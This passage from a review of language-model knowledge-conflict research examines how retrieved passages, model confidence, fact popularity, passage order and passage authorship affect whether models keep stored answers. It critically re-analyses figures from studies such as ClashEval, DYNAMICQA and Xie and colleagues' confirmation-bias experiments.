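A check on the persuasion scores supports that caution. The researchers compared passages that changed the model's answer to the one in the passage with passages that did not. The successful passages had significantly higher scores for 59% of open questions but only 34% of yes-or-no questions. This may help explain why Du and colleagues, who counted accepted claims instead of measuring shifts, found no reliable advantage for "definitely" even on yes-or-no questions.

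### Shifts towards a chosen answer

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) added the missing direction with a targeted persuasion score, which measures whether a passage moves a model toward or away from a particular answer. The researcher chooses the answer, usually the one in the passage. The score is the model's distance from complete certainty in that answer without the passage, minus its distance with the passage.

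The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Work is the amount of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves. In the simplest version, every other answer is 1 unit from the target. The Wasserstein distance is then 1 minus the target's probability, and the score is the change in that probability. The table gives both scores for the earlier examples, with the contrary answer as the target.

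| Probability of the stored answer | Persuasion score | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 90% to 20% | 1.36 | 0.70 |
| Falls from 50% to 5% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Rises from 50% to 95% | 0.49 | −0.45 |

The targeted score differs between the last two cases, whereas the persuasion score is the same for both. The targeted score is still higher for the fall from 90% to 20% than for the fall from 50% to 5%, because it also measures how far the probability moves. To find out which passage the model follows more often, a researcher needs the final probabilities or a count of answers.

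Other versions of the score give partial credit for coming close to the target. Suppose the target rating for a film is 9 out of 9, and a review shifts all of a model's probability from a rating of 1 to a rating of 7. The simplest score is zero, because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed. A score based on the distance between ratings is 8/9 − 2/9 = 0.67.

Such scores can detect effects that a count of answers misses. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and varied the position of the negative one. It had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle. This effect was visible in the distance-based score but not in the models' ratings. The method needs a finite list of possible answers. In these experiments it also used only the probability of the next token, so it couldn't distinguish answers that begin with the same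 token.

Neither score separates the strength of a passage from the model's starting confidence. The next table adds both scores to the earlier example, in which an ideal reasoner reads a contrary passage with a strength of 10 to 1.

| Stored answer before | Stored answer after | Persuasion score | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 29% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
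| 50% | 9% | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Persuasion scores for the same passage differ almost fivefold depending on the model's initial confidence, so low susceptibility on famous entities may reflect only high initial confidence. The scores are highest at 80% confidence, so they do not fall steadily as confidence rises.

### Confidence and the size of the error

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured confidence directly and varied how wrong the document was. They collected documents on six subjects, had GPT-4o write a question about each, and altered the answer in the document by different amounts.

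| Subject | Questions | Source | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | UpToDate, a medical reference site | 0.1 to 10 times the true value |
| Figures in the news | 238 | Associated Press | 0.1 to 10 times the true value |
| Olympic records | 191 | Wikipedia | 0.1 to 10 times the true value |
| Years | 200 | Wikipedia | Up to 100 years earlier or later |
| Names | 200 | Wikipedia | Slight, significant or comical |
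| Places | 200 | Wikipedia | Slight, significant or comical |

The paper gives a total of 1,294 questions, but these counts add up to 1,278. The name Bob Green would become Rob Greene with a slight alteration, Bilgorn Grevalle with a significant one and Blob Lawnface with a comical one.

One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to match a document that gave the correct dose of 30 mg or a moderately wrong dose of 45 mg. It stayed with 20 mg when the document gave a dose further from the correct one, such as 3, 12 or 300 mg.

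The same pattern held across the dataset, where models adopted the document's value less often the further it was from their own answer. At the same size of error, Claude Opus adopted wrong values about 30% less often than GPT-4o. The pattern is stronger evidence than a correlation across different facts, because the researchers changed the value while keeping the question and most of the document the same. It also fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that models resist implausible passages more than plausible ones.

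Some of the reference answers are wrong. One of the paper's examples gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. Automatic question writing probably introduced other similar errors, though the paper gives no estimate of how many.

Wu and colleagues measured confidence in the three models whose token probabilities they could obtain: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. They averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the answer each model gave without a document, and compared that confidence with how often the model adopted the document's answer. Higher confidence went with lower acceptance on all six subjects, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject and model. A slope of −0.45 means that acceptance falls by 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence. Confidence mattered more for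 questions about years than for questions about the news.

These slopes describe average behaviour. Because the plots average answers within ten bands of confidence, they don't show how well confidence predicts a single answer. The slopes also depend on the prompt. The standard prompt told models to use the retrieved text to answer. When the researchers instead invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement, it accepted fewer answers from the documents overall, and acceptance fell more steeply as its confidence rose.

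Confidence was also a poor guide to whether the models were right. Llama-3 gave its answers an average probability of 73% but answered only 23% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o's figures were 68% and 47%. A model that resists documents when its confidence is high will therefore keep some wrong answers. Even so, Wu and colleagues found confidence useful enough to base a rule on it for choosing between the model's own answer and the document's.

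### Two figures for context bias

*ClashEval* is best known for finding that GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the document more than 60% of the time. The paper also lists GPT-4o's "context bias" as 30.4%. The larger figure comes from the following results, which cover cases where only the model's answer or only the document was right.

| Model | Kept its own correct answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Adopted the document's correct answer |
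|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

The first two percentage columns use only cases where the model was right and the document was wrong. In the rest of those cases, the model gave a third answer. The last column uses only cases where the document was right and the model was wrong.

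The two figures for context bias have different denominators. In a set of 200 questions where GPT-4o is right on 100 and the document is right on the other 100, GPT-4o would adopt the document's wrong answer about 61 times. That is 60.8% of the 100 cases where this mistake is possible, but 30.4% of all 200. The same calculation turns Claude Opus's 31.3% into 15.7% and reproduces the smaller figures for the other four models. The larger figures match the paper's written definition and measure how often a false document overrides a correct answer.

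The table also shows that Claude Opus kept its correct answers much more often than GPT-4o when the document was wrong, with a memorization ratio of 65% against 35%. When the document was right, the two models accepted its answer almost equally often. Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from incorrect ones, not just less likely to change its answer. Many of the altered values were absurd, which probably made this easier. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

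### Facts that change over time

An answer can also be hard to overturn because the fact has changed over time or been disputed. A model's training data may contain several answers to who leads a company, but only one to where a dead author was born. *DYNAMICQA* compares three kinds of fact. Static facts have no recorded edits to their Wikidata entry, and temporal facts have several. Disputable facts come from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where one editor had reversed another's change.

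The static and temporal questions come from PopQA. Each has two passages, a Wikipedia extract containing the original answer and a copy in which a similar name replaces that answer. Each disputable question has two rival versions of the same text. There are 5,689 questions and 11,378 question-passage pairs in total. The researchers tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They called a case "persuaded" if the model switched to the passage's answer, and "stubborn" if it repeated its earlier answer despite a different one in the passage.

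| Model | Static: persuaded / stubborn | Temporal: persuaded / stubborn | Disputable: persuaded / stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% / 6.2% | 61.0% / 9.4% | 63.8% / 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% / 5.4% | 51.6% / 7.0% | 62.5% / 6.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% / 6.9% | 44.8% / 7.5% | 59.5% / 7.4% |

Static facts were the easiest to overturn in all three models. This surprised the researchers, because a fact that never changes should appear consistently in the training data. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on retrieval-augmented generation to correct outdated answers, because the facts that change are harder to overturn.

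But without a passage, the models answered only 9% to 13% of the static questions and 7% to 10% of the temporal ones correctly. In most of the persuaded cases, they therefore replaced a wrong answer, and half of the passages on static and temporal facts were true. The result is better evidence of how readily models take an answer from a passage than of how firmly they keep a correct one.

Changeable facts did not make the models much more stubborn either. The share of stubborn cases was only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points higher than for static facts, while the share of persuaded cases was 17 to 19 points lower. Most of that drop reflects an increase in answers that matched neither the passage nor the model's earlier answer. Judging by the accuracy figures in the paper, these rose from about 9% on static facts to 24% on temporal ones for Llama-2, from 18% to 36% for Mistral, and from 25% to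 42% for Qwen2. Passages on changeable facts may mention several possible answers, or the questions may be harder to interpret. Either would lower the persuasion rate without the model relying on its memory.

### Changeability against popularity

The researchers also tested whether changeability or popularity was the better predictor. For Llama-2 on temporal facts, they correlated each property with a version of the persuasion score that groups answers by meaning. The number of Wikidata edits had a correlation of −0.27, so the model's answers tended to shift less for facts with more edits. Subject popularity had a weak correlation of 0.10, in the opposite direction from what earlier work would suggest.

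They then used all the properties together to predict whether a case was persuaded or stubborn. They put the predictors on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the effect of raising a property by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

| Predictor | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Popularity of the answer | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
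| Popularity of the subject | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Variety of answers with the passage | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Variety of answers without the passage | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Variation explained (R²) | 0.139 | 0.116 | 0.197 |

The paper describes this as a logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes and has coefficients that are hard to read as percentages. However, the intercepts are 0.87, 0.88 and 0.86, exactly the shares of persuaded cases when only persuaded and stubborn cases are counted. An ordinary linear regression would give that result. If the researchers ran one, a coefficient of −0.08 means that one standard deviation more edits lowers the chance of persuasion by 8 percentage points, from an average of 87%.

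On this evidence, changeability is the strongest single predictor for Llama-2. For Qwen2 it leads answer popularity by only one point, about the size of the reported error, and for Mistral it is slightly behind answer popularity. Subject popularity and answer popularity also have separate effects, and a rise of one standard deviation in both has a combined effect of 8 to 10 points, at least as large as the effect of the edits. The evidence supports changeability as an additional predictor, but not the claim that it matters more than popularity.

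Together, the five predictors account for 12% to 20% of the variation in outcomes, as measured by R². The researchers attribute these low values to their use of realistic passages and facts, and low values are common when the outcome is yes or no. Still, the predictors would be of little use for predicting what a model will do with one particular fact.

It is also unclear why facts with more edits were harder to overturn. The researchers propose that a model stores several competing answers to a changeable question, so a passage has to override all of them. If so, answers about changeable facts should vary more than answers about static facts. The researchers tested this by sampling ten answers to each question and measuring how much their meanings varied. Answers about changeable facts varied slightly more in Mistral and Qwen2, but slightly less in Llama-2.

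The models' initial probabilities suggest a simpler explanation. Before reading any passage, the models assigned the passage's answer a lower probability for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. A less likely answer needs stronger evidence, whether or not other answers compete with it. The number of edits is also a rough measure of how changeable a fact is, because people may edit a database entry to correct a mistake or add detail when nothing in the world has changed.

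The weak effect of answer variety may be compatible with the finding in *ClashEval* that confidence predicted acceptance, because the two studies measured different things. *ClashEval* used the probability of the answer the model gave, while *DYNAMICQA* used the variety of meanings in a sample of answers. The models in *DYNAMICQA* also got most questions wrong, and differences in certainty between guesses may have little to do with how well a model knows a fact.

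### Entity facts and multi-step questions

Most of these studies use questions about single facts, such as who directed a film. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such questions with ones that need several steps of reasoning. The researchers took 898 questions from PopQA and 1,000 true-or-false questions from StrategyQA, translated them into ten languages, and tested six models. Each model answered first without a passage, then with one in the same language as the question.

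When a passage contradicted a correct first answer, the models kept their answer 13.4% of the time on PopQA and 28.4% on StrategyQA. When the first answer was wrong and the passage was right, they corrected themselves more than 80% of the time on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are less likely to abandon answers they reach by reasoning. The difference between the datasets was large for some models and absent for others. In English, Qwen3-80B kept 17.8% of its correct answers on PopQA and 51.4% on StrategyQA, while Aya-Expanse-8B kept 13.3% and 11.8%.

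The question format could account for much of the contrast. A model that guessed at random would keep about half of its correct answers on true-or-false questions, but almost none when it has to produce a name. On StrategyQA, several of the smaller models scored close to 50% without a passage in some languages, so many of their correct answers were probably guesses. The passages also came from different sources, Wikipedia for PopQA and a language model for StrategyQA. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to ask both kinds of question in the same format and write the passages in the same way.

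Unlike English-only studies, the translations keep the questions the same while the model's knowledge varies by language. GPT-4o-mini answered 52.7% of the PopQA questions correctly in English and 26.1% in Bengali, yet it kept 10.2% of its correct answers in English and 13.3% in Bengali. If knowing more in a language made a model more resistant, it should have kept a larger share in English. However, the comparison may be confounded by popularity, because the facts that the model knows in Bengali are probably among the most famous ones.

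On StrategyQA, Zhao and colleagues link resistance to how much training text a language has. The rates of retained answers were 30.7% for English and 30.3% for German, compared with 25.1% for Turkish and 25.9% for Bengali. But Icelandic, with far less text than English, had a rate of 30.5%, while Japanese had 26.0%. The differences between languages are small, and the amount of text doesn't explain them well.

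### Other explanations for the correlations

Popular facts differ from obscure ones in more than how often a model has read them. They may involve different relationships, have answers that are easier to guess, or be paired with less plausible contrary answers. A regression can adjust for these differences only if the researchers have measured them. A correlation between popularity and resistance to contrary premises therefore can't show what would happen if a model had read the same fact more often.

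Models sometimes accept a false premise only because they don't know the fact it contradicts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on prompts that contradicted facts about capitals, authors, companies and other subjects. Some smaller models almost never gave the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one. Those models couldn't name the author without the false claim either, so they had no stored answer for the prompt to override.

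The main part of the study by Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. In that experiment, models given a false capital for a country still answered with the true one more often if the country appeared more often in their training data. Each prompt contains a false capital followed by a question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Fouilhé and colleagues used more than 47,000 such prompts and estimated each country's frequency in training data from general word counts. The original pattern appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models, but not in some of the larger ones, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

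Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Models with much more training data may have learned even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer matters, or general word counts may not match the text these models were trained on. A third possibility is that the answers hardly varied. With this form of question, Qwen3-14B gave the true capital in 0.0% of cases in a related test and Qwen3-32B in 2.1%. If a model almost always accepts the false claim, no property of the country can predict when it will resist. The same problem affects current commercial models. Jeripity Venkata regressed acceptance on page views in five models and found near-total acceptance of lone contrary claims for both famous and obscure facts.

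Small changes to the prompt can affect the answer far more than the choice of country does. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the true capital rose from 0% to 95%. In another test, they inserted about 100 words on plant cells between the false claim and the question. One Pythia model then accepted the false capital in 93% of cases instead of 29%, while several Qwen3 and Ministral models accepted it less often than before. A correlation found with one form of prompt may therefore not hold for another, even in the same model.

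Changing the prompt does not change the facts being tested. To learn whether repeated exposure to a fact during training makes a model resist contrary premises, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different numbers of copies of that fact, then give them the same contrary passage.

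## Supporting and contradicting passages shown together

A search program usually returns several documents, and some may agree with what the model learned in training while others contradict it. Single-passage experiments can't test this case because nothing in the prompt supports the stored answer. Xie and colleagues therefore gave their models supporting and contrary passages together. All eight models kept their stored answers far more often than when they read only contrary passages. The researchers called this confirmation bias, but an unbiased model could behave the same way.

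### One passage on each side

In the basic version, a model reads a passage it wrote to support its stored answer and a passage ChatGPT wrote to contradict that answer, in random order. Other versions add a second passage to one side or both. The table gives the memorization ratios on PopQA.

| Model | 1 supporting, 2 contrary | 1 of each | 2 of each | 2 supporting, 1 contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
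| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

When shown one supporting and one contradicting passage, ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B still gave the contrary answer more often than the stored one. Five other models kept between 52% and 58% of their stored answers, and only GPT-4 clearly favored its stored answers. The paper's summary, that models "tend to cling to their parametric memory", therefore fits GPT-4 much better than ChatGPT.

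On StrategyQA, the ratios ranged from 50.0% for ChatGPT to 87.0% for Vicuna-7B. They exclude "Uncertain" answers, which ChatGPT gave on 33.7% of these questions and PaLM2 on 41.8%.

In the four models the researchers examined, the ratio also rose with the popularity of the entity in the question, measured by page views. GPT-4 kept about 80% of its stored answers on the most popular questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that models' stored answers about popular entities are firmer because the training data mentions those entities more often.

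### The order of the passages

Xie and colleagues also tested four models with the order of the two passages fixed. The last column of the table is the average over both orders, which estimates a model's preference for one side without the effect of position.

| Model | Supporting passage first | Contrary passage first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
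| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 58.1% |

Llama2-7B mostly gave the answer in whichever passage came last. The share of responses that matched the answer in the supporting passage was about 8 points above an even split, while the order of the passages moved that share by 49.5 points. Testing only one order would have suggested either that the model readily departs from its stored answers or that it almost never does, depending on the order used.

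The paper gives GPT-4's ratio for randomly ordered passages as 65.4% in one place and 61.9% in another. The lower figure is probably the better estimate, because it matches the average of the two fixed orders in the table.

The effect of passage order differed between question sets. On StrategyQA, Llama2-7B's ratio was 84.0% with the supporting passage first and 86.2% with it second. ChatGPT's ratio had barely changed with order on PopQA, but on StrategyQA it fell from 59.5% with the supporting passage first to 42.2% with it second.

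Newer models are still sensitive to order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models biomedical questions with two conflicting documents. Reversing the documents changed 18.6% of answers on average, ranging from 11.4% to 25.2% across models. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested models with paragraphs from real web pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting paragraph came first, and the other models showed the same tendency. But *MillStone* (2025) notes that larger models in the *ConflictBank* experiments favoured later passages. These results don't support a general rule that models favour the first or the last passage, so experiments need to include both orders.

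### The number of passages

Models usually gave the answer that most passages supported, but GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B each kept about half of their stored answers when contrary passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

The uneven mixes can show whether a model favours one side. If its answers depended only on the number of passages on each side, its ratio with one supporting and two contrary passages and its ratio with the numbers reversed would add up to 100%. The sums are 141% for GPT-4, 137% for Vicuna-33B and 116% for ChatGPT, so these models favoured their stored answers. The sums for Llama2-70B and PaLM2 are 95% and 86%, so these models slightly favoured the contrary answers.

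PaLM2's figure may be wrong, however. Its ratio was 15.8% both with two contrary passages alone and after the researchers added a supporting one. The same addition raised every other model's ratio by at least 18 points. The repeated number could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Xie and colleagues also report that the bias grows when both sides have more passages. This held for seven of the eight models on PopQA, where going from one passage per side to two raised their ratios by 4.5 to 24 points but lowered PaLM2's from 56.8% to 53.9%. On StrategyQA, it held for only three models, whose ratios rose by about 10 points or more, while the other five changed by less than 2.

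The larger sets of passages also differed in who wrote them. To get more evidence, the researchers added human-written texts, mostly from Wikipedia, that supported the true answer, and had ChatGPT write further passages to balance the sides. A human-written text therefore supported the model's stored answer when that answer was right and contradicted it when it was wrong. These new kinds of text could explain some of the change in results between one passage per side and two.

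How the evidence is divided also affects which answer a model chooses. In StrategyQA, several facts together support an answer. When the researchers split the facts behind ChatGPT's preferred answer into separate passages but kept the opposing evidence in one, ChatGPT switched to the opposing answer in 38.2% of cases.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found a similar majority effect when they varied the ratio of truthful to misleading passages given to Llama2-7B. Whether a model should follow the majority depends on where the passages come from. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records in a prompt from the number of independent sources behind them. For example, two articles that report the same measurement are two records but one source for that claim.

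Naphade tested whether models distinguish agreement between documents from repetition of a single document. Each model received a set of documents that all opposed its initial answer. Some sets contained different documents, and others contained paraphrases of one document. The four models changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases with different documents and in 70% to 77% with paraphrases. Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for agreement.

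That conclusion may be too strong. Web searches found fewer than five different paragraphs per side on average, while a program could write as many paraphrases as the test needed, so the paraphrased sets may often have been larger. In Llama-3.1-70B, different documents also worked better than paraphrases when the prompt contained only one or two. When the prompt already contained a document on each side, the models changed their answers less often, and paraphrases had less influence.

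### Irrelevant passages

Search programs also return passages unrelated to the question. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama2-7B one to three such passages from PopQA searches, with or without a supporting and a contrary passage.

| Model and irrelevant passages | Stored answer | Contrary answer | Irrelevant answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 3 alone | 5.9% | – | 10.6% | 83.5% |
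| ChatGPT, 3 with one passage per side | 45.6% | 48.8% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama2-7B, 3 alone | 5.0% | – | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama2-7B, 1 with one passage per side | 63.5% | 33.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama2-7B, 3 with one passage per side | 58.9% | 27.8% | 13.1% | 0.2% |

Irrelevant passages had little effect on ChatGPT's answers when relevant passages were also present. They affected Llama2-7B more, and its share of irrelevant answers grew from 2.6% to 13.1% as the number of irrelevant passages rose from one to three. Llama2-7B's memorization ratio rose slightly, from 65% to 68%, even though it gave fewer answers from memory, because the ratio excludes irrelevant answers.

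The rows with only irrelevant passages bear on the dispute over bias, because both models gave the stored answer in no more than 6% of those cases even though nothing in the prompts contradicted it. The likely reason is the instruction to answer from the passages, since none of them supported the stored answer. The same instruction may explain much of the main result. When every passage is contrary, only the contrary answer follows the instruction. Adding a supporting passage makes the stored answer acceptable too, so a model could start giving it without any change in how it weighs evidence.

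Instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. Pham and Tran allowed models to use their own knowledge and gave them one wrong document on questions the models could answer correctly unaided. A Qwen model still answered only 8.2% of these correctly, and a Llama model 12.0%. When the models first wrote notes from their stored knowledge, the figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. The notes work somewhat like a supporting passage, although they also mark which claims in the document conflict with that knowledge. Writing out stored knowledge evidently makes a model more likely to use it.

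### Many retrieved passages

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* examined mixed evidence before Xie and colleagues did, and on a larger scale. It mainly studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system built on T5 that reads 100 retrieved passages at once. On average, the answer appeared in about 17 of the passages for each Natural Questions question and 21.5 for each TriviaQA question. The researchers replaced the answer in some of the passages that contained it and left the rest unchanged.

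When researchers altered a random half of the passages to support a substitute answer, the system gave the original answer in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25% on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers concluded that the system uses its stored knowledge to break ties between conflicting passages.

Their follow-up makes that explanation less certain. They separated questions whose answers had appeared in the system's question-answering training from those whose answers had not. When every passage was altered, the memorization ratio for unfamiliar answers in Natural Questions was only 0.45%, so the system showed almost no sign of having stored them. When half of the passages were altered, the ratio for unfamiliar answers was 62%, not far below the 71% for familiar ones. Stored knowledge too weak to show up when every passage is altered might still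 decide the answer when passages conflict. But the unaltered passages were written about the original answer, so they probably fitted it better than the word-swapped passages fitted the substitute.

The system still gave the original answer more often when the researchers used more plausible substitutes. With substitutes that were correct under another reading of the question, it gave the original in 51% of cases and the substitute in 27%. However, the researchers inserted these substitutes into the old passages, so the surrounding text could still have favoured the original.

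The researchers altered all the relevant passages except the three that received the most attention inside the network. Although the altered passages greatly outnumbered the unaltered ones, this system still gave the original answer in 69% of cases on Natural Questions and the substitute in 12%. A system's answer can therefore depend more on which passages support it than on how many do.

In this study, the system favoured the original answer when the evidence was mixed. Jeripity Venkata cites the study as evidence that a system given many passages responds to mixed evidence as it would to a single conflicting passage, with a memorization ratio below 3.6%. But that figure comes from a test in which the researchers had altered the answer in every passage, so none supported the original.

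### Confirmation bias or a prior belief

Under the Bayesian benchmark, if the two passages were equally strong, an ideal reasoner that considered each stored answer more likely than the contrary one would keep every stored answer, for a memorization ratio of 100%. A reader with no initial opinion would average 50%. By this standard, with one passage on each side, GPT-4 gave up too many stored answers and ChatGPT gave up even more.

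Real passages vary in strength, and an ideal reasoner would drop a stored answer when the contrary passage outweighed both the supporting passage and its initial belief. The correct ratio is therefore below 100%, but we can't tell from the experiment how far below. Stronger initial belief in popular facts could also explain the popularity effect without any bias.

Bias could lie in unequal weight for the two passages, but a model could also count its initial belief too heavily. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give to that belief. Their equation for the odds of a proposed answer against another is:

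log odds after the evidence = w × log odds before it + strength of the evidence

For a Bayesian reasoner, w is 1. A higher value means that the model gives its own belief too much weight, and a lower value too little. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. At w = 0.4, initial odds of 19 to 1 count as about 3.2 to 1, so the model treats a belief of 95% as if it were 76%.

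Although the models gave their own beliefs too little weight, they still accepted a proposed answer more readily when they already considered it likely. An ideal reasoner would do the same, so this tendency alone isn't bias. The experiments proposed one answer at a time, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 when it is 127, so they don't show how models weigh two opposing passages about a fact.

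One result from Xie and colleagues comes closer to showing unequal treatment of evidence. When they cut the contrary passage shown to ChatGPT down to its bare answer, it lost most of its influence. Cutting down the supporting passage instead barely changed the share of stored answers (42.7% to 43.9%). But the supporting passage consisted of background that ChatGPT had itself supplied, so removing it from the prompt took away little information that the model did not already have. An unbiased reader might also need an explanation for a surprising claim and none for a familiar one.

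A better test would give the same pair of passages to models with opposite stored answers. Researchers would measure how far each passage alone shifts each model's answer, then check whether the effects add up when the model reads both. The label would be justified if each model gave extra weight to the passage that agreed with its stored answer, beyond the effect of its initial odds. None of the studies discussed here ran that test.

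### Confidence when the evidence is mixed

An ideal reasoner should also become less certain when good evidence is partly contradicted. *From Evidence to Belief* tested this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with true evidence, with a version in which every sentence contradicted the original, and with all the true evidence plus contradictions of half of its sentences. The table shows the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on science questions.

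| Model and measure | No evidence | True evidence | Contradicting evidence | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, confidence | 85.1% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 67.0% | 84.1% | 57.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o, confidence | 92.5% | 98.6% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 73.0% | 91.5% | 67.5% | 90.5% |

Both models responded to the mixture almost exactly as they did to true evidence alone. This helped accuracy, but the contradictions barely affected their confidence. Contradicting evidence alone did not reliably lower confidence either. Across the question sets, only GPT-4o showed a statistically significant fall. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1%, while its accuracy dropped from 7.8% to 2.3%.

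These results depart from Bayesian updating, but they don't show a preference for stored answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 17.5 points higher with the mixture than with no evidence, so it must have replaced many wrong initial answers even though some sentences contradicted the correct ones. The study also didn't separate evidence that agreed with a model's first answer from evidence that opposed it, and the mixture contained twice as many true sentences as contradictions.

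*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* found a similar insensitivity. After the researchers altered half of the relevant passages on Natural Questions, the system's probability for the correct answer fell in only about 50% of cases. A model's confidence in an answer can thus fail to drop when the evidence becomes less clear, whichever answer it favors.

### Who wrote the passages

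A model may also favour a supporting passage for its style. Each of the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested wrote its own supporting passages, but ChatGPT wrote the contrary passages for all of them. If models prefer text they wrote themselves, the other seven had a reason to favour the supporting side that was unrelated to their beliefs. ChatGPT, which wrote both passages, had the lowest ratio. One model is weak evidence, and Vicuna-7B's ratio was also below half, but the pattern fits a preference for self-written text.

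*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested directly whether models favour generated passages over retrieved ones. Each question came with a passage retrieved from Wikipedia and a model-written passage of about the same length, and only one of the two led to the correct answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when the generated passage led to the correct answer and 17.7% when the retrieved passage did. GPT-3.5 and two Llama2 models also strongly favoured generated text. The models favoured text written by other models too, though usually less than their own.

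When the generated passage, the retrieved passage and the stored answer all disagreed, GPT-3.5 followed its own generated passage in 67.8% of cases, the retrieved one in 12.9% and its stored answer in 0.9%. The preference for the generated passage was as strong as before, so it did not depend on that passage agreeing with the stored answer.

Two features of the text explain part of the preference for generated passages. Generated passages shared more words with the question than retrieved ones did, and the preference increased with this difference. They were also complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of fixed length. The researchers tested completeness by cutting off longer generated passages at the end of a sentence, while keeping length and similarity to the question roughly constant. They scored the preference from −1 (always the retrieved passage)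 to 1 (always the generated one). Cutting the passages lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.49 in GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 in Llama2-13B.

This makes the findings of Jin and colleagues, who also report confirmation bias, harder to interpret. They had each model write a passage supporting its stored answer and added it to the evidence. When the stored answer was wrong, the opposing evidence came from Wikipedia, so the model's own writing was set against retrieved text. A real search can return a document that repeats the model's mistake, but usually not in the model's own words.

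Authorship may also help explain another of their results. When three passages all opposed ChatGPT's stored answer, its memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 50.7% if that answer was wrong and 18.1% if it was right. The researchers interpret this as stubbornness about errors and compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. But ChatGPT had written the false passages that opposed its correct answers, while the passages that opposed its wrong answers were factual material from Wikipedia. The gap may arise partly because ChatGPT is more likely to accept text like its own.

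The way Xie and colleagues selected questions could also have raised the ratios they reported. They kept a question only if the supporting passage, shown alone, led the model back to its stored answer, but they did not require the contrary passage to pass the same test. The remaining questions therefore had supporting passages that had already worked once and stored answers that were firmer than average.

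As a rough estimate, if each model would have given the contrary answer to every question that this check removed, GPT-4's ratio with one passage on each side would fall from 65.4% to about 63%, and Vicuna-33B's would fall from 51.7% to about 43%. The drop is smaller for GPT-4 because the check removed only 3.9% of its answers, compared with 16.6% of Vicuna-33B's. The check could therefore account for the small preference in Vicuna-33B but not for the larger one in GPT-4.

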